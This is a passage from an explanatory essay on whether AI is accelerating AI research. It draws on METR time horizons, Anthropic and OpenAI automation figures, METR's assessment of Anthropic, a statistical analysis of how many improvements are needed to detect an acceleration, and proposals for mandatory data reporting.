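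It is harder to tell whether growth has sped up again since then. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models are too few to show that growth slowed, but they don't suggest that it accelerated either. METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its existing tasks can measure.

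The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar break in its trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. AI was contributing little to AI research at the time, so feedback probably does not explain most of that acceleration.

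A new training method can speed up progress for a while without any feedback. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computing, the company can increase that share tenfold without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning uses half, its computing can no longer grow much faster than the company's total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

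### What the companies count

AI companies have published many figures about their own use of AI, but most measure how much work AI does rather than how fast research is progressing. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

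Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, examined what the eightfold figure could mean. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instant, they could produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise means they now produce far more code for each hour of other work. They may be testing more ideas because tests now take less work, while finding good ones about as often as before.

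Another figure comes closer to measuring research. Chan and colleagues cite a September report from Anthropic in which the share of research and development done by AI, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% is representative of the work as a whole and AI does it instantly, the earlier formula for unautomated tasks gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The speed-up could be larger if AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if the automated work is less important than the rest.

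OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures both the use of agents and their success. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Until June, agents had run for less time than people worked. But these figures measure running time, and an hour of an agent's time could be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. Agents still needed a lot of help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

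Agents' success rates on tasks with a clear outcome generally rose between January and July, across several task lengths. Researchers also gave agents a wider range of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. A higher success rate doesn't speed up research proportionally, because the tasks that agents fail may be the ones that delay it.

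Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is improving faster at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. In one test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another test, models saw research sessions up to a point where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and suggested what to do next. The judge, a separate copy of Claude that knew how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. But when Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had made a strong decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

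Google is less specific. Chan and colleagues report that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though how much they use it varies by task. This does not show whether research has sped up.

### A doubling at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, and conducted about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

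The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap arose because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

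Estimates of acceleration can depend heavily on when the analyst assumes the change began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, compares two versions of an earlier estimate by Anthropic. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second version depends much more on a single jump. The post suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model than its predecessors, in which case progress could return to a slower pace.

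Including models that the public can't use also changes the estimate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7 and that adding its recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. The internal models make it harder to argue that Mythos was a single step up in an otherwise steady trend, as one could from the public models alone. An outside observer would therefore get a less accurate picture, and get it later.

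In past models, a 7-point rise on Epoch's index has gone with a tripling of training compute. If the same holds for AECI, a gain of 15.5 points a year corresponds to about 11 times as much compute each year, and a gain of 28.8 points to about 92 times as much. Doubling the yearly point gain would therefore square the yearly compute multiple.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet progress had only doubled, perhaps partly because people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work at most twice as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group,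 perhaps because they knew that earlier research had found gaps between perceived and actual gains.

Survey design can also make results misleading. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Controlled experiments would avoid some of these problems, but they have become hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to decline, so the results would tend to understate the gain.

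Even an accurate figure for staff productivity doesn't directly measure overall progress, which also depends on the rest of the research process. When employees reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. Both guesses can be extended to other gains if we assume that progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of research labour.

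| Gain in research labour | Progress if a fivefold gain doubles it | Progress if a 40-fold gain doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 times | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |

METR's estimate of a doubling falls between the two figures in the bottom row, so it is consistent with the employees' estimate. It doesn't confirm that estimate, because a smaller productivity gain under Redwood's conversion could produce the same result.

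### Feedback or more spending?

Faster progress can come from more chips, more staff or better methods, as well as from AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. The acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes besides AI too.

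OpenAI's data have a similar problem. The number of experiments per researcher has risen along with the use of coding agents, and it reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing supply has also grown greatly since 2025, which would allow more experiments even if the agents contributed nothing.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic at about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the combined revenue grew, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

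Suppose one company begins with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another begins with 1 and grows 10-fold.

| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |
| 4 | 1,501 | 10,000 | 11,501 | 8.0-fold |

The total's growth rate will level off just below 10-fold a year, but someone who saw only the total might fit a superexponential curve to it and predict a singularity. An index of AI capabilities can mislead in the same way if it combines skills that improve at different steady rates.

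Even if AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, that wouldn't prove that the research loop is above its threshold. In Burtsev's model, progress can be fast without being self-amplifying. Above the threshold, progress would keep speeding up without more chips or researchers, but Anthropic has kept adding both. A single doubling in speed could also come from a tool that helps once and then stops improving. Stronger evidence would be a series of gains in research speed, each resulting from better AI, after accounting for growth in staff and computing.

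METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Readers can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

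### How many improvements does it take to tell?

Slower recovery from disturbances can warn of some tipping points, but it can't be used to detect an acceleration in AI progress, which has no resting state to return to. Li and colleagues worked out how soon an observer with perfect records could detect an acceleration in their model, where improvements of equal size arrive at random moments. The observer records the exact time of every improvement and has to decide whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which gives exponential growth, or whether each one raises the rate at which later ones arrive.

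Random timing makes acceleration hard to detect early. In the model, the standard deviation of the wait for the next improvement equals the average wait, so a one-week wait could follow a three-week wait even if the underlying rate of improvement hasn't changed. A few short waits in a row are therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

Let h be the size of each improvement, so that 10% improvements have h = 0.1. Each one multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^(λ−β), where λ − β is the amount by which the growth exponent exceeds 1. The logarithm of the rate therefore rises by

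ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h)

with every improvement. After k improvements, the two explanations differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the rate. Each wait provides evidence roughly in proportion to the square of this difference. Adding up these squares over n improvements gives about ℓ²n³/3. To keep the chance of either kind of mistake (a false alarm or a missed acceleration) down to a chosen level, the total has to reach 4z², where z comes from the bell curve and is 1.645 for a 5% chance. Solving for n gives

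n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3)/ℓ^(2/3).

For 10% improvements and the λ − β of 0.39 from Chan and colleagues, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953 = 0.0372. The formula then gives n = 3.19 / 0.111, or about 29. It becomes exact only for very small improvements, and Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30. With 29, the chance of a mistake is still 5.4%.

By the thirtieth improvement, software is about 17 times as good as at the start, and improvements arrive three times as often. The table extends the comparison to other sizes, with progress starting at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

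| Size of each improvement | Number needed, by the formula | Exact number | Average months until then | Months left before the singularity (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubling | 8 | 9 | 17.3 | 0.85 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 3 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.08 to 0.64 |

An observer can detect acceleration much earlier when progress comes from many small improvements than when it comes from a few large ones. If each improvement doubles the quality of software, the observer can't be confident that progress is accelerating until it is already about eleven times as fast as at the start. Someone outside a company who sees only major new models may be closer to this case than to one where each improvement is 1%. The match isn't exact, because a new model combines many smaller advances, whose random delays partly average out.

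Real observers also have a harder task than the one in the model, who knows the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues' analysis suggests but does not prove that the observer needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. For 10% improvements that means about 46, which would leave roughly three months. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a very slight acceleration looks almost the same as none. An observer who repeats the test after every improvement will also raise more false alarms than one who tests once.

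### Acting before the answer is clear

A government that needs a year to prepare can't wait for such a test. For improvements that each double software quality, Li and colleagues calculate that a twelve-month response must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. A response that began when the doubling time was 4.5 months, where the calculation above starts, would have a 14% chance of coming too late. This assumes that λ − β is 0.39 and that AI already does all of the research, which isn't yet true.

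The uncertainty about r also leads to a wide range of possible waiting times. Li and colleagues turned one of Ho and Whitfill's ranges for r, 0.73 to 2.09, into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the singularity in the simple growth equation is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely long waits. A single expected date would therefore be a poor basis for planning.

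Company thresholds face the same difficulty. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research. Outside experts at METR had access to internal data, but their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible, and could not establish, that the company's models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

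Ord argues that no set of local measurements can settle whether growth will explode, since that depends on how the feedback loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached. If a 1% rise in capability now makes progress more than 1% faster in absolute terms, that is some evidence for an explosion, but the effect could weaken later. Near the threshold, tiny differences in this effect lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI capability are far too rough to detect those differences. Ord therefore recommends also tracking how the effect changes over time and how far the generation time could fall.

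Several kinds of data could still narrow the range of possibilities considerably. The table lists proposals from Chan and colleagues, Ord, and Ho and Whitfill, along with the gaps in the company figures.

| Data | What it would help to find out |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and dates for unreleased models | Whether the best models are improving faster, before the public can see it |
| Research spending on staff, on computing for experiments and on running AI researchers | How much of the acceleration comes from feedback, and the value of r |
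| Yearly gains in software efficiency | Whether the AI workforce could keep growing on a fixed stock of chips |
| The share of research contributions made by AI, for each kind of task | Which tasks are still holding research up |
| Time taken by pretraining and by reinforcement learning | How short a trip around the loop could become |
| Results from teams given randomly chosen amounts of computing | How easily more research labour could replace chips |

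The companies hold almost all of this information. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report it in a standard form to officials and independent auditors. Confidential reports would partly address McCandlish's worry about helping other developers, though the public would still have to rely on the auditors' conclusions without seeing all the evidence.
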